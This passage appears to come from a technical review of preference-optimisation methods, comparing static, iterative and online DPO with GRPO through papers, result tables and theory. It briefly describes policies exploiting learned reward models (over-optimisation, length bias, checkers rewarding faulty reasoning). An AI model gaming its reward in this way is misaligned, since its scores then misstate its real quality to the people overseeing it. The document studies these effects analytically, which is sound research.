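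To test this, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model with true labels, and the loss of variety disappeared. It came back when the 72-billion-parameter model judged the answers, because even this stronger judge accepted some wrong answers and training concentrated on them.

The gap also depends on how researchers ask the verifier for its verdict. When the verifier only chose between "Correct" and "Incorrect", the gap almost disappeared after one round, but it lasted longer when the verifier had to write a justification. Combining several kinds of verdict widened the gap. For Qwen-2 72B, three methods gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points on their own and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three.

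Self-judging can also fail from the start. On trivia questions, the gap was below 1 point for every Qwen-2 model, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve, filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B from 8.8 to 25.8 per cent but barely changed that of the smaller models.

### What confidence alone can teach

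*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme form of self-judging, in which the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the model already gives it. If the latest policy is also the reference model, putting this reward into the objective used here gives

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.5, each round cubes the odds between two answers. A good answer that starts with probability 0.6 rises to 0.77 after one round, but one that starts at 0.2 falls to 0.015. The labels contain no random error, yet they help only where the model already gives the good answer the higher probability.

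Suppose a model starts with a 0.6 probability of giving the good answer on six prompts in ten, and a 0.2 probability on the other four. Its average accuracy then rises from 44 per cent to 47, 58 and 60 over three rounds, and never exceeds 60. The model improves without outside information, then levels off once it always gives the answer it preferred at the start.

A model can improve by grading answers, because it may detect errors that it often makes when writing. How much it improves depends on how many of these errors it can detect.

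### A decline in the fourth round

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) may have run into a limit of this kind with image generation in *BideDPO*. Their model generates an image from a text prompt and a second input, such as a depth map that shows how far away each part of the scene should be. Ordinary DPO tended to make images follow the depth map more closely but the text less closely, so BideDPO uses separate preference pairs for the two goals.

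The current model generates both pairs of images. In the text pair, the preferred image comes from a detailed prompt and the rejected one from a simpler prompt. In the depth pair, the researchers extract a depth map from the preferred image, and the rejected image is the model's attempt to redraw the scene from that map. A vision-language model, which reads both images and text, checks that the images match the detailed prompt where they should.

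| Round | Images that match the text, % | Error against the depth map |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49 | 177.0 |
| 1 | 84 | 164.0 |
| 2 | 85 | 158.9 |
| 3 | 88 | 159.6 |
| 4 | 86 | 166.3 |

Zhou and colleagues hypothesise that the decline occurred because the model had begun to overfit to the biases of their automatic pipeline by the fourth round. They suggest that the training images may have become less varied, and that the preferred and rejected images may have become too similar for the model to learn much from them. The depth pairs are especially prone to this second problem because a better generator redraws the scene more faithfully, which makes the rejected image less useful.

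They did not test the hypothesis, and the decline may not be real. The test had 100 cases, so the drop from 88 to 86 per cent is only two images, and each score has a sampling error of more than 3 points. The depth error also rose slightly above its round-one level, which makes chance a little less likely as the explanation. Human raters confirmed the 84 per cent success rate from round one but did not rate the later rounds, so it is unknown whether the automatic judge missed a larger decline. The early plateau is much clearer, since the first round gained 35 points and the next two gained only 4 between them.

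### Learning from two weak answers

Geng and colleagues found that a model can improve by training on preference pairs in which both answers come from weaker models. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had not yet had preference training. For each prompt, they paired an answer from Llama 3.2 3B with one from Llama 3.2 1B. They always marked the larger model's answer as preferred, without using a judge to compare the two.

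In *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) report that the student started at 76.0 per cent on GSM8K, above both the 3B model (75.7) and the 1B model (44.4). DPO raised the student's score to 81.5, while imitating the 3B model's answers instead lowered it to 70.3.

| Preference pairs for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | GSM8K, % | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 81.5 | 61.1 |
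| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 79.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 83.4 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 84.2 | 63.0 |

Pairs from two small Qwen models did about as well on average as the original Tülu 3 data, which contain GPT-4o-graded answers from much stronger models.

The student can learn more from a correctly ordered pair than from either answer alone, because DPO learns from the difference between them. If both answers share a flaw, such as a clumsy format, its effects on the gradient largely cancel. The rest of the gradient comes from what the 3B model does better than the 1B model, and the student can go further in that direction than either model.

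Geng and colleagues isolated this effect using the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B originally averaged 5.9 headings. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it averaged 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. When the preference was reversed, it averaged 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it averaged 6.1. The direction of the preference clearly drove the change, but the pairs didn't limit how far it went. A consistent bias in a judge could push a policy just as far.

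The rule of preferring the larger model's answer is often wrong about individual pairs. It agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5 per cent of the pairs from the two Qwen models. Relabelling those pairs with GPT-4o changed the average score only from 63.4 to 62.9, so the disagreements did little harm.

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for logistic regression, where each model is a direction in space and is more accurate the closer it points to the true direction. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher make with the true direction. The useful part of the signal is

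$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2)$$

It is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, even if the student is better than both. Training can still fail if the teachers' errors reinforce the student's own, but randomly chosen errors rarely do this in a space with many dimensions. For a student with 80 per cent accuracy and teachers with 70 and 60 per cent, at least 90 per cent of teacher pairs help if the space has more than 2,000 dimensions.

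The theorem guarantees an improvement, but it may be very small. If all three models' errors are unrelated, the student in this example peaks at about 80.2 per cent accuracy. Training on the same signal indefinitely would lower its accuracy towards 57 per cent, because the teachers' errors would accumulate. DPO would slow that decline by giving less weight to pairs that the policy already orders correctly. The useful signal also shrinks as the student improves, and is 14 times weaker at 95 per cent accuracy than at 80. Language models trained on similar text may share more errors than randomly chosen teachers would, which would make the theorem's assumption optimistic.

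### Where the gains from weak pairs stop

To find the limits in language models, Geng and colleagues trained the student on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o graded a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The student's score rose with the difference in grade between the preferred and rejected answers, then levelled off at a difference of about 0.55. The quality of the preferred answers also mattered, but raising it above the student's own level made little difference.

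Two pairings made the student worse, even though the preferred answers were excellent and correctly ranked above the rejected ones. In both, the preferred answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model. The rejected answers came from the 32-billion model in one pairing and the 14-billion model in the other. During training, the student became less likely to give either answer. Geng and colleagues suspect that it was learning to avoid good behaviour, since even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

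The gains were also smaller when the student had already had preference training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by only 0.4 points on average over eight benchmarks when it was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family. It lost 0.7 points when it was trained to prefer the 3B model's answers. Developers have nevertheless found the approach useful. Geng and Lambert report that Olmo 3, an open model from December 2025, was trained on such pairs, and that the developers of SmolLM3 arrived at a similar recipe.

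These experiments suggest that better labels won't always raise the score at which a model levels off. Most of the datasets with a large enough difference in quality between the paired answers brought Tülu-3-8B-SFT to about the same score, whether the labels came from GPT-4o or from a rule that didn't depend on what the answers said. But all of the experiments trained the student once on a fixed set of pairs, so they don't show whether weak pairs could sustain several rounds of improvement.

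## Does online training reach higher with the same reward model?

Online training usually reaches higher. With the same reward model and loss, a policy trained on fresh answers finishes well above one trained on the starting model's answers, in both chat and mathematics. The answers don't have to be new at every step, and their freshness matters much more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. The advantage is harder to explain when the reward model was trained on the same pairs as static DPO, because the reward model then adds no information. The advantage seems to arise partly because a reward model learns more from those pairs than a policy does.

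### One reward model, several refresh rates

Lanchantin and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, varied the refresh interval $s$ from static DPO to online DPO, and used GRPO as the reinforcement-learning alternative. For mathematics, they used about 257,000 problems with known answers, and a program checked the results. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, with standard errors in brackets. Math500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH.

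| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Static DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

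Static DPO gained 6.3 points on Math500, a little over half of online DPO's 11.3. The scores of the four runs trained on more recently generated answers are too close to rank.

The chat experiments used 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. Athene-RM-8B, an openly available reward model, scored the answers in every run. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
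|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Static DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Two column headings in the original table are swapped, as the error margins and a later table in the same paper make clear. Lanchantin and colleagues report average gains of online over static DPO of 56.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and 45.6 per cent on Arena-Hard, based on the swapped headings. With the headings corrected, the gains are 57.8 and 44.4 per cent, so the mistake hardly affects the conclusion.

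The gap is much wider in chat than in mathematics. With GPT-4o as the judge, static DPO gained 7.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and online DPO gained 30.8. The same reward model labelled the pairs for both runs, so better labels can't explain the difference.

However, neither experiment isolates the effect of fresher answers. In mathematics, the semi-online and online DPO runs updated the reference model, which alone can raise the score a policy can reach, while the static run kept the original. In chat, every run kept the original reference model, but the number of distinct pairs may have varied. Training lasted 1,500 updates of 32 prompts each, or about 48 passes over the prompts, so the online run could label up to 48,000 pairs. A static run with one pair per prompt would have had only 1,000.

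These weaknesses don't overlap. The reference model can't explain the gap in chat, and repeated prompts are much less of a problem in mathematics, where there were many problems to draw on. Tang and colleagues also trained on the same number of pairs as an online run, but in shuffled order, and this did little better than ordinary static pairs on most tasks. Together, these results are strong evidence that fresh answers help.

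How often the answers need refreshing seems to depend on the prompts. Refreshing them every 100 updates worked well in mathematics but was too unstable in chat. In mathematics, 100 updates covered 6,400 problems, a small part of the collection, whereas in chat they would have covered every prompt more than three times. This may explain the difference in stability, but other settings differed too.

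### DPO or GRPO?

The DPO and GRPO losses perform similarly when both train on fresh answers, with Math500 scores 0.6 points apart. In chat, online DPO leads GRPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.7 points with one judge and 7.9 with the other. On Arena-Hard, it leads by 5.1 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge but trails by 3.9 with GPT-4o. On the same tests, online and static DPO differ by 12 to 30 points.

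Lanchantin and colleagues also tried combining features of the two losses. To let DPO learn from a whole group of answers, they paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and averaged the loss over all the pairs. If three of eight answers are correct, this gives 15 pairs instead of one. The results barely changed, and adding the GRPO loss made no substantial difference either. GRPO's Math500 score rose from 55.7 with four answers per problem to 58.1 with eight, but was 57.6 with twelve.

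They also tried adding a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, as POWER-DL and AIPO do. It brought no benefit, apparently because preferred answers were not losing much probability in these runs. Tang and colleagues saw the largest fall in probability in static training, so the added term may help little when answers are freshly sampled.

This compares complete training recipes, though, because the KL penalties differed. GRPO used a coefficient of 0.001 throughout, while DPO used 0.1 in mathematics and 0.01 in chat. In mathematics, GRPO kept its original reference model, but its very weak penalty allowed the policy to move far from its starting point. Online DPO also allowed this, despite its stronger penalty, because it kept updating its reference model. This may be why the scores were so close.

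### What a higher score can hide

The policy trained online for chat became much worse at mathematics. Its score fell from 47.4 to 35.0 on Math500 and from 23.7 to 15.0 on AMC23. Lanchantin and colleagues then trained models on both chat and mathematics with online DPO. GPT-4o judged the chat answers.

| Online DPO training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
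| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model from the same family, scores 67.2 on Math500 but only 43.5 on AlpacaEval 2. After training on 1,000 chat prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model beats it by 19 points on AlpacaEval 2 but solves about half as many maths problems. The smaller model seems unlikely to have become the better assistant overall. The benchmark and the reward model probably give higher scores to some of the same features of an answer, and online training is good at producing them.

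The table also shows that chat-only training had not reached the highest score possible for this model. Further training on mathematics raised the chat-trained model's AlpacaEval 2 score by another 9.1 points. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the chat benchmarks include maths and programming questions, where a checkable reward captures something a reward model misses. The highest chat score came from training on mathematics first and chat second, but that run used 100,000 chat prompts instead of 1,000, which could account for much of its lead.

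Online training also made chat answers longer, because the reward model tended to give longer answers higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore chose checkpoints by a reward adjusted for length. In mathematics, answers became much shorter in the run that never updated its reference model, possibly because short answers were more likely to be correct at the start of training. In stable runs, answers gradually lengthened.

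Online and semi-online training also sharply reduced the policy's entropy in mathematics. Entropy is high when a policy spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one. It fell with both DPO and GRPO, even when the length of the answers was stable, though it fell less in chat. Static DPO showed no fall, but its answers came from the unchanged starting model, so the measurement couldn't have detected one. Adding a reward for high entropy did not reliably prevent the decline. With less varied answers to compare, a policy that improves quickly may also run out of training signal sooner.

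The tables give only the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show when any of the runs levelled off. Lanchantin and colleagues also tested only one starting model. The error margins in mathematics come from generating 50 answers per problem, and repeated training runs might vary more.

### A reward model that adds no information

In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiment, each fresh answer gave the policy new information, because the reward model that judged it, Athene-RM-8B, had been trained on outside data. But online training often outperforms static DPO even when the reward model is trained only on the pairs that static DPO uses, as in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

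Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, explain why this is odd. According to a theorem called the data processing inequality, processing data can't add information about its source. Fitting a reward model and using it to label new answers are both forms of processing. No person has judged those answers, so any information their labels contain about human preferences was already in the original pairs or in the starting model, and static DPO has access to both.

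They also prove that, under ideal conditions, the two routes lead to the same policy. Static DPO searches for the policy whose implicit reward, $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$, best explains the labels. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the same set of rewards. It will then find the same best fit, and the policy that is optimal for that reward is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right) = \pi(y)$$

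Reinforcement learning therefore returns the policy that DPO would have found directly. The proof assumes that both methods find their exact optimum and that the policy network can represent the best policy.

Swamy and colleagues then tested the theory by training Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy, with one extra layer, and learned from the same human comparisons. Their "online DPO" is a single round of iterative training. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. GPT-4o compared the trained models' summaries with summaries written by people.

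| Training | 1.4B model, win rate % | 2.8B model, win rate % |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Static DPO, one pass | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Static DPO, two passes | 52.2 | not given |
| New answers from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Static DPO, then new answers from the resulting model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Using the reward model added about 6 points at both sizes, with the same loss and number of updates. The answers in that comparison came from the fine-tuned model before any preference training, so the gain didn't depend on the policy having already improved. However, the static pairs came from various other models, which makes them less relevant to this policy's own mistakes.

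To remove that difference, Swamy and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 1.4-billion-parameter model, using static pairs that the fine-tuned model wrote and GPT-4o labelled. Static DPO now reached 56.8 per cent. Using the reward model to label more answers from the same fine-tuned model raised this only to 58.8, but labelling answers from the DPO-trained model raised it to 65.2. So a reward model with no outside information helped most when it labelled answers from a policy that had already been trained with DPO. Some of the 8.4-point gain may come from the additional training, since a second pass over the static pairs had added 2.5 points in the first experiment.

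### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that a good reward model is simpler than a good policy. Judging whether a summary is faithful to the post may be fairly easy, while writing a faithful summary requires a long series of good choices. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, they will learn the reward model more accurately than the policy from the same preference pairs. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas static DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the pairs but aren't optimal for any simple reward.

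This is consistent with the theorem about information, because the pairs contain the same information in both cases. The two-stage method adds the assumption that the standard of quality is simple, and it needs fewer pairs when that assumption is right.

They first considered several other explanations. If redundant examples merely made it easier to search for a good policy, more prompts should have helped, but nearly tripling them raised the win rates by only about half a point. A better KL penalty can't fully explain the gap either, because static and online DPO used the same loss and type of penalty. They accept that this kind of penalty, which relates to coverage, contributes to the gap.

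To test whether judging summaries is simpler, they varied the size of the reward model and had it choose the best of up to 25 summaries. For a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters worked nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and a reward model larger than the policy wasn't noticeably better. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models raise the peak, but they optimised much harder, selecting from as many as 60,000 answers. A small reward model may be good enough to choose among 25 ordinary summaries and still fail under heavier optimisation.

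The explanation also predicts that the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks with the 1.4-billion-parameter model:

- In the first, the summary was only two words long, so there was little difference in difficulty between recognising a good answer and producing one. New answers raised the win rate from 21.9 to 23.2 per cent.
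- In the second, the measure of quality was ROUGE-L, which counts the words that a summary shares, in order, with a hidden reference summary. A perfect judge would need to know the reference, and a model that knew it could simply copy it. The score went from 0.354 with static DPO to 0.352 with new answers.

Both predictions came true, but the results also fit other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset can represent them better, and the coverage theory also implies a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L task, the reward model had no access to the reference summaries, so its judgements of new answers may have been too poor to help. A stronger test would make judging harder without shortening the answers or withholding information needed to judge them.

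### Which model is too limited?

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with RLHF when the reward model or the policy can't represent the right solution. RLHF here means reinforcement learning on a reward model fitted to preferences. Even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, which method performs better depends on whether the limitation is in the reward model or the policy.

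| What the networks can represent | Quality of the final policy |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the best policy | RLHF and DPO are equal |
| The true reward, but not the best policy | RLHF is at least as good as DPO, static or online |
| The best policy, but not the true reward | Static DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| Neither, with the same set of rewards available to both methods | RLHF and static DPO are equal, and online DPO can beat both |
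| Neither, with one set of rewards larger than the other | Either can win |

When a policy is too limited to represent the ideal solution, the training method determines which approximation it learns. Static DPO fits the preferences in its pairs as closely as possible, including those between answers the finished policy would rarely give. Reinforcement learning maximises the reward for the policy's own answers, minus the penalty. If the reward model is the weaker part, reinforcement learning passes its errors on to the policy, whereas DPO avoids them by learning directly from the pairs.

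When online DPO beats both methods in Shi and colleagues' analysis, the true source of the preferences labels its new answers. Those labels add information that a reward model fitted to the old pairs can't provide, so this case doesn't solve the information puzzle.

Their account of limited data is closer to the puzzle. A reward model only has to score complete answers. A policy writes one token at a time, so the probability of each token has to reflect how good the rest of the answer is likely to be. For the best policy, the value of a token $y_t$ that doesn't end the answer is

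$$q^*(y_t) = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{q^*(s)/\beta}\right]$$

where $s$ is the next token and the average follows the reference model. At the last token, $q^*$ is the reward itself.

Suppose an answer gets a reward of 2 if it ends well and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is 1. The reference model ends well 10 per cent of the time after opening A and 50 per cent of the time after opening B. The reward model only needs to learn what a good ending looks like, but the policy must also learn that A is worth $\log(0.9 + 0.1e^2)$, or 0.49, and B is worth $\log(0.5 + 0.5e^2)$, or 1.43. The best policy therefore multiplies the reference model's odds of B over A by about 2.6, even though neither opening is rewarded directly. In a long answer, nearly every token needs a similar adjustment.

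Shi and colleagues prove this for a task with two-token answers, where only $k$ of the $d$ features of the first token affect the reward. With $n$ pairs, the reward model's average squared error in the reward gaps is at most of the order of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. DPO's error is at least of the order of $d/n$, because the value of likely continuations makes the policy depend on many more features.

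If 10 out of 10,000 features matter and there are 10,000 pairs, these expressions give about 0.1 for the reward model and 1 for DPO, ignoring constants. With about 1.1 million pairs, the two values are equal. The theorem therefore guarantees the reward model an advantage only for small datasets. It also relies on a fitting method designed to favour solutions with few active features. Ordinary reward models are not fitted this way, although neural networks may favour simple solutions anyway.

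Their experiments used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and preferences about safe answers. With between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, a separate reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, especially with few pairs. Freezing half of the policy's layers gave RLHF the advantage, while freezing nearly all of the reward model's layers gave DPO the advantage. The results agree with the theory over three runs per setting, but the models are small and the researchers imposed the limitations deliberately.

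The two papers also explain the ROUGE-L result differently. Swamy and colleagues take the lack of improvement as evidence that judging and writing are equally hard in that task. Shi and colleagues cite it as a case where the policy is too limited for online DPO to help. Trying a larger policy would test this, since new answers should start to help if policy size was the obstacle.

### How much of the gap needs new answers?

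If a reward model learns more from the same pairs, static training might benefit from it too. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested this in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, using Pythia models and Anthropic's dialogue data, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. They trained a smaller reward model, which they call an explicit preference model, from the same checkpoint and on the same pairs as static DPO. It estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, and was better at picking the best and worst answers from sets of 2 to 16 new ones.

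One reason may be that DPO memorises labels more easily than an explicit reward model does. When Zhang and colleagues assigned the training labels at random, DPO fitted them almost perfectly within three passes and got worse at predicting real preferences. The explicit model stayed close to chance on both the random labels and the real preferences. The two models differed only in their output layer and its loss. With real data, DPO could likewise fit individual mistakes in the labels. The test covers one model size and one learning rate, so it doesn't show that reward models in general resist memorisation.

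Their method, DP3O, trains on the original answers but softens the labels. The explicit model estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the labelled winner is really the better answer. DP3O mixes this estimate with the original label, which counts as a probability of 1:

$$t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

It then trains the policy to predict $t$. Ordinary DPO is the case where $\alpha$ is 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the explicit model gives the winner a probability of 0.6, the target is 0.8, and the loss is lowest when the margin between the implicit rewards is 1.39. If the explicit model gives 0.95, the loss is lowest at a margin of 3.66. Ordinary DPO would keep increasing both margins. DP3O therefore separates two nearly tied responses much less than two responses with a clear preference between them.

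The experiments make it possible to divide the online advantage roughly into two parts. All models in this table have 2.8 billion parameters. Each figure is the average of two win rates, one against the starting model and one against the preferred answers in the dataset.

| Source of the labels | Original answers | New answers, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit model | 63.3 (DPO) | 66.8 |
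| Explicit model, winner and loser only | not given | 72.7 (iterative DPO) |
| Explicit model, probabilities | 68.0 (DP3O) | 74.3 |

The gap between static and iterative DPO is 9.4 points. New answers alone added 3.5 points and an explicit reward model alone added 4.7, so each accounts for a substantial part of the gap. New answers still added 6.3 points when the labels were probabilities from the explicit reward model, so better labels evidently don't replace new answers.

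Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but it closes only half of the gap on this measure. DP3O beats the starting model 82.7 per cent of the time, close to iterative DPO's 84.3, but it beats the preferred answers in the dataset only 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1. DP3O is faster, taking 1.55 hours instead of 2.67. However, iterative DPO had not levelled off. Its average win rate rose from 41.2 to 61.8 to 72.7 per cent over the three rounds, each with a new third of the prompts, so further rounds might have increased its lead over DP3O.

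The advantage of new answers depended on label quality. Zhang and colleagues flipped some of the original labels before training either the policy or the explicit model.

| Labels flipped, % | Static DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3 | 68.0 | 72.7 |
| 30 | 49.1 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| 45 | 37.6 | 39.9 | 11.3 |

With 45 per cent of the labels flipped, iterative DPO got worse every round. Its explicit reward model had learned little that was correct, and each round trained the policy on answers that model overrated, much as in over-optimisation. The static methods were affected less because they trained on a fixed set of answers. So online training can do better or worse than static training with the same reward model, depending on how accurate that model is.

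Lanchantin and colleagues' results show that an explicit preference model can't fully explain the advantage of online training. In their chat experiment, Athene-RM-8B labelled the pairs for both static and online DPO, yet online DPO scored 23 points higher on AlpacaEval 2. Fresh answers appear to help in themselves, and using a separate reward model to judge them helps further when the original pairs are limited.

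### A different result for images

The near-tie between GRPO and online DPO may not hold outside language. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) applied GRPO to an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in a series of steps, and found that it did better than online DPO. Both methods learned from images generated during training, so fresher data can't explain the difference.

The most plausible reason is that the DPO loss is less exact for this kind of image model than for text models. As in Kalisz and colleagues' protein experiments, it usually relies on differences in prediction error instead of exact probabilities. *Flow-GRPO* adds randomness to each generation step, which gives the step a probability that GRPO can use directly.

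GRPO's use of graded rewards from a whole group of images could also help. This explanation is weaker, because GRPO also used graded rewards in Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments and gained no consistent lead. The baseline may also have had less tuning, since the image paper was written to promote GRPO. Running online DPO with the same step-by-step probabilities as GRPO would show whether the loss itself is at fault or only the approximation.

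## Does reinforcement learning with checkable answers keep improving?

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers levels off too, although its gains can last for thousands of updates. The level it reaches depends on the model's size, the maximum answer length and the numerical precision of the training code. Iterative DPO with the same kind of reward has come close to reinforcement learning on maths benchmarks while using less compute. Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably.

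### What a checker removes and what it leaves

A checkable reward removes the errors that cause over-optimisation, because there is no learned reward model for the policy to exploit. A wrong answer can't score highly just because it resembles good answers, and the labels don't become less accurate as the policy improves.

The supply of useful problems can still run out, as it does for preference pairs, and checkers make mistakes as well. If the stored answer to a problem is wrong and none of the policy's eight answers matches it, every reward is zero and the mistake does no harm. But if seven answers are right and the eighth matches the wrong stored answer, GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of about 2.6 and each right one about −0.4. Many passes over the same problem would teach the model the error. Other checkers reject correct answers, and *TinyV* (2025) reports that reducing such rejections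 improves reinforcement learning. A rule that checks only the final answer also rewards faulty reasoning that reaches the right number.

### Iterative DPO with the same kind of reward

If the reward model caused the plateau in iterative training, iterative DPO should do much better with an answer checker instead. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. They ran six rounds of training on about 8,000 of the harder problems in the MATH training set. In each round, the model wrote several answers to every problem, and DPO trained it on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. They call the result DPO-VP, for "verifiable pairs".

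All the models in the table started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last column is the unweighted average of the three larger tests, MATH500, Minerva-Math and OlympiadBench.

| Model | Training | Problems | Computing | Average of five tests | Average of three larger tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | | | 32.0 | 35.3 |
| DPO-VP | iterative DPO | 8,000 | 4 A800s, about 1 day | 48.2 | 49.0 |
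| DPO-R1-Zero | iterative DPO | 200,000 | not given | 47.0 | 48.5 |
| SimpleRL-Zero | reinforcement learning | 8,000 | 32 H100s, 1.5 days | 48.8 | 49.4 |
| PURE-VR | reinforcement learning | 8,000 | 8 A100s, 1 day | 47.7 | 52.8 |

DPO-R1-Zero appears to come from Online-DPO-R1, a project by Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025). They scored answers by rule and trained on pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each problem, which leaves only two reinforcement-learning systems in the comparison. DPO-VP scored slightly higher than DPO-R1-Zero using a small fraction as many problems, so a shortage of problems was probably not the main limit at this level.

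DPO-VP scores about the same as both reinforcement-learning systems on the average of five tests. But AMC23 has only 40 problems and AIME24 only 30. One AIME24 problem changes the average by 0.67 points, more than the gap between DPO-VP and SimpleRL-Zero, and the sampling error on each average is over 2 points. PURE-VR scores higher than DPO-VP on each of the three larger tests, by an average of 3.8 points. So iterative DPO came close to reinforcement learning here, but a real difference of several points would be easy to miss.

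Tu and colleagues say that DPO-VP needs only one processor with 80 GB of memory. They used four, and estimate that training on one would take about three days. PURE-VR used roughly twice as much processor time as DPO-VP, on similar hardware. SimpleRL-Zero used twelve times as much as DPO-VP and six times as much as PURE-VR, on faster hardware. Since PURE-VR also uses reinforcement learning, most of SimpleRL-Zero's processor time can't be inherent in the method.

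Even with the checker, Tu and colleagues found the usual slowdown, with performance nearly converged after three rounds. They then raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose less probable tokens more often, from 0.7 to 1.0 for two rounds and to 1.2 for the last. Performance improved further, which they attribute to the more varied answers. This supports the view that later rounds stall partly because the answers have become too similar, though the extra rounds may have helped regardless of temperature. They still think DPO lacks the exploration needed for sustained improvement in long training.

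The starting model also matters a lot. In a separate experiment, a single round of DPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on four maths tests from 56.7 to as much as 64.0, but it raised Llama-3.1-8B's average only from 25.4 to 26.5. A method that seems to match reinforcement learning on Qwen models may not do so on others.

### What a later stage adds

Many developers use both preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025), which document openly published model families, both describe supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. *Limite 1B* (2026), a recipe for a small model, also puts DPO before its first reinforcement-learning run. If reinforcement learning raises scores that further DPO would not have raised, that would be good evidence that it goes further than preference optimisation.

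Such a test needs carefully chosen benchmarks. *Tulu 3* takes its reinforcement-learning problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, and adds instructions whose constraints a program can check, like those in IFEval. A gain on these three benchmarks after the last stage would partly reflect practice on the same kind of question. DPO on the Tülu 3 preference data had already improved GSM8K scores in Geng and colleagues' experiments.

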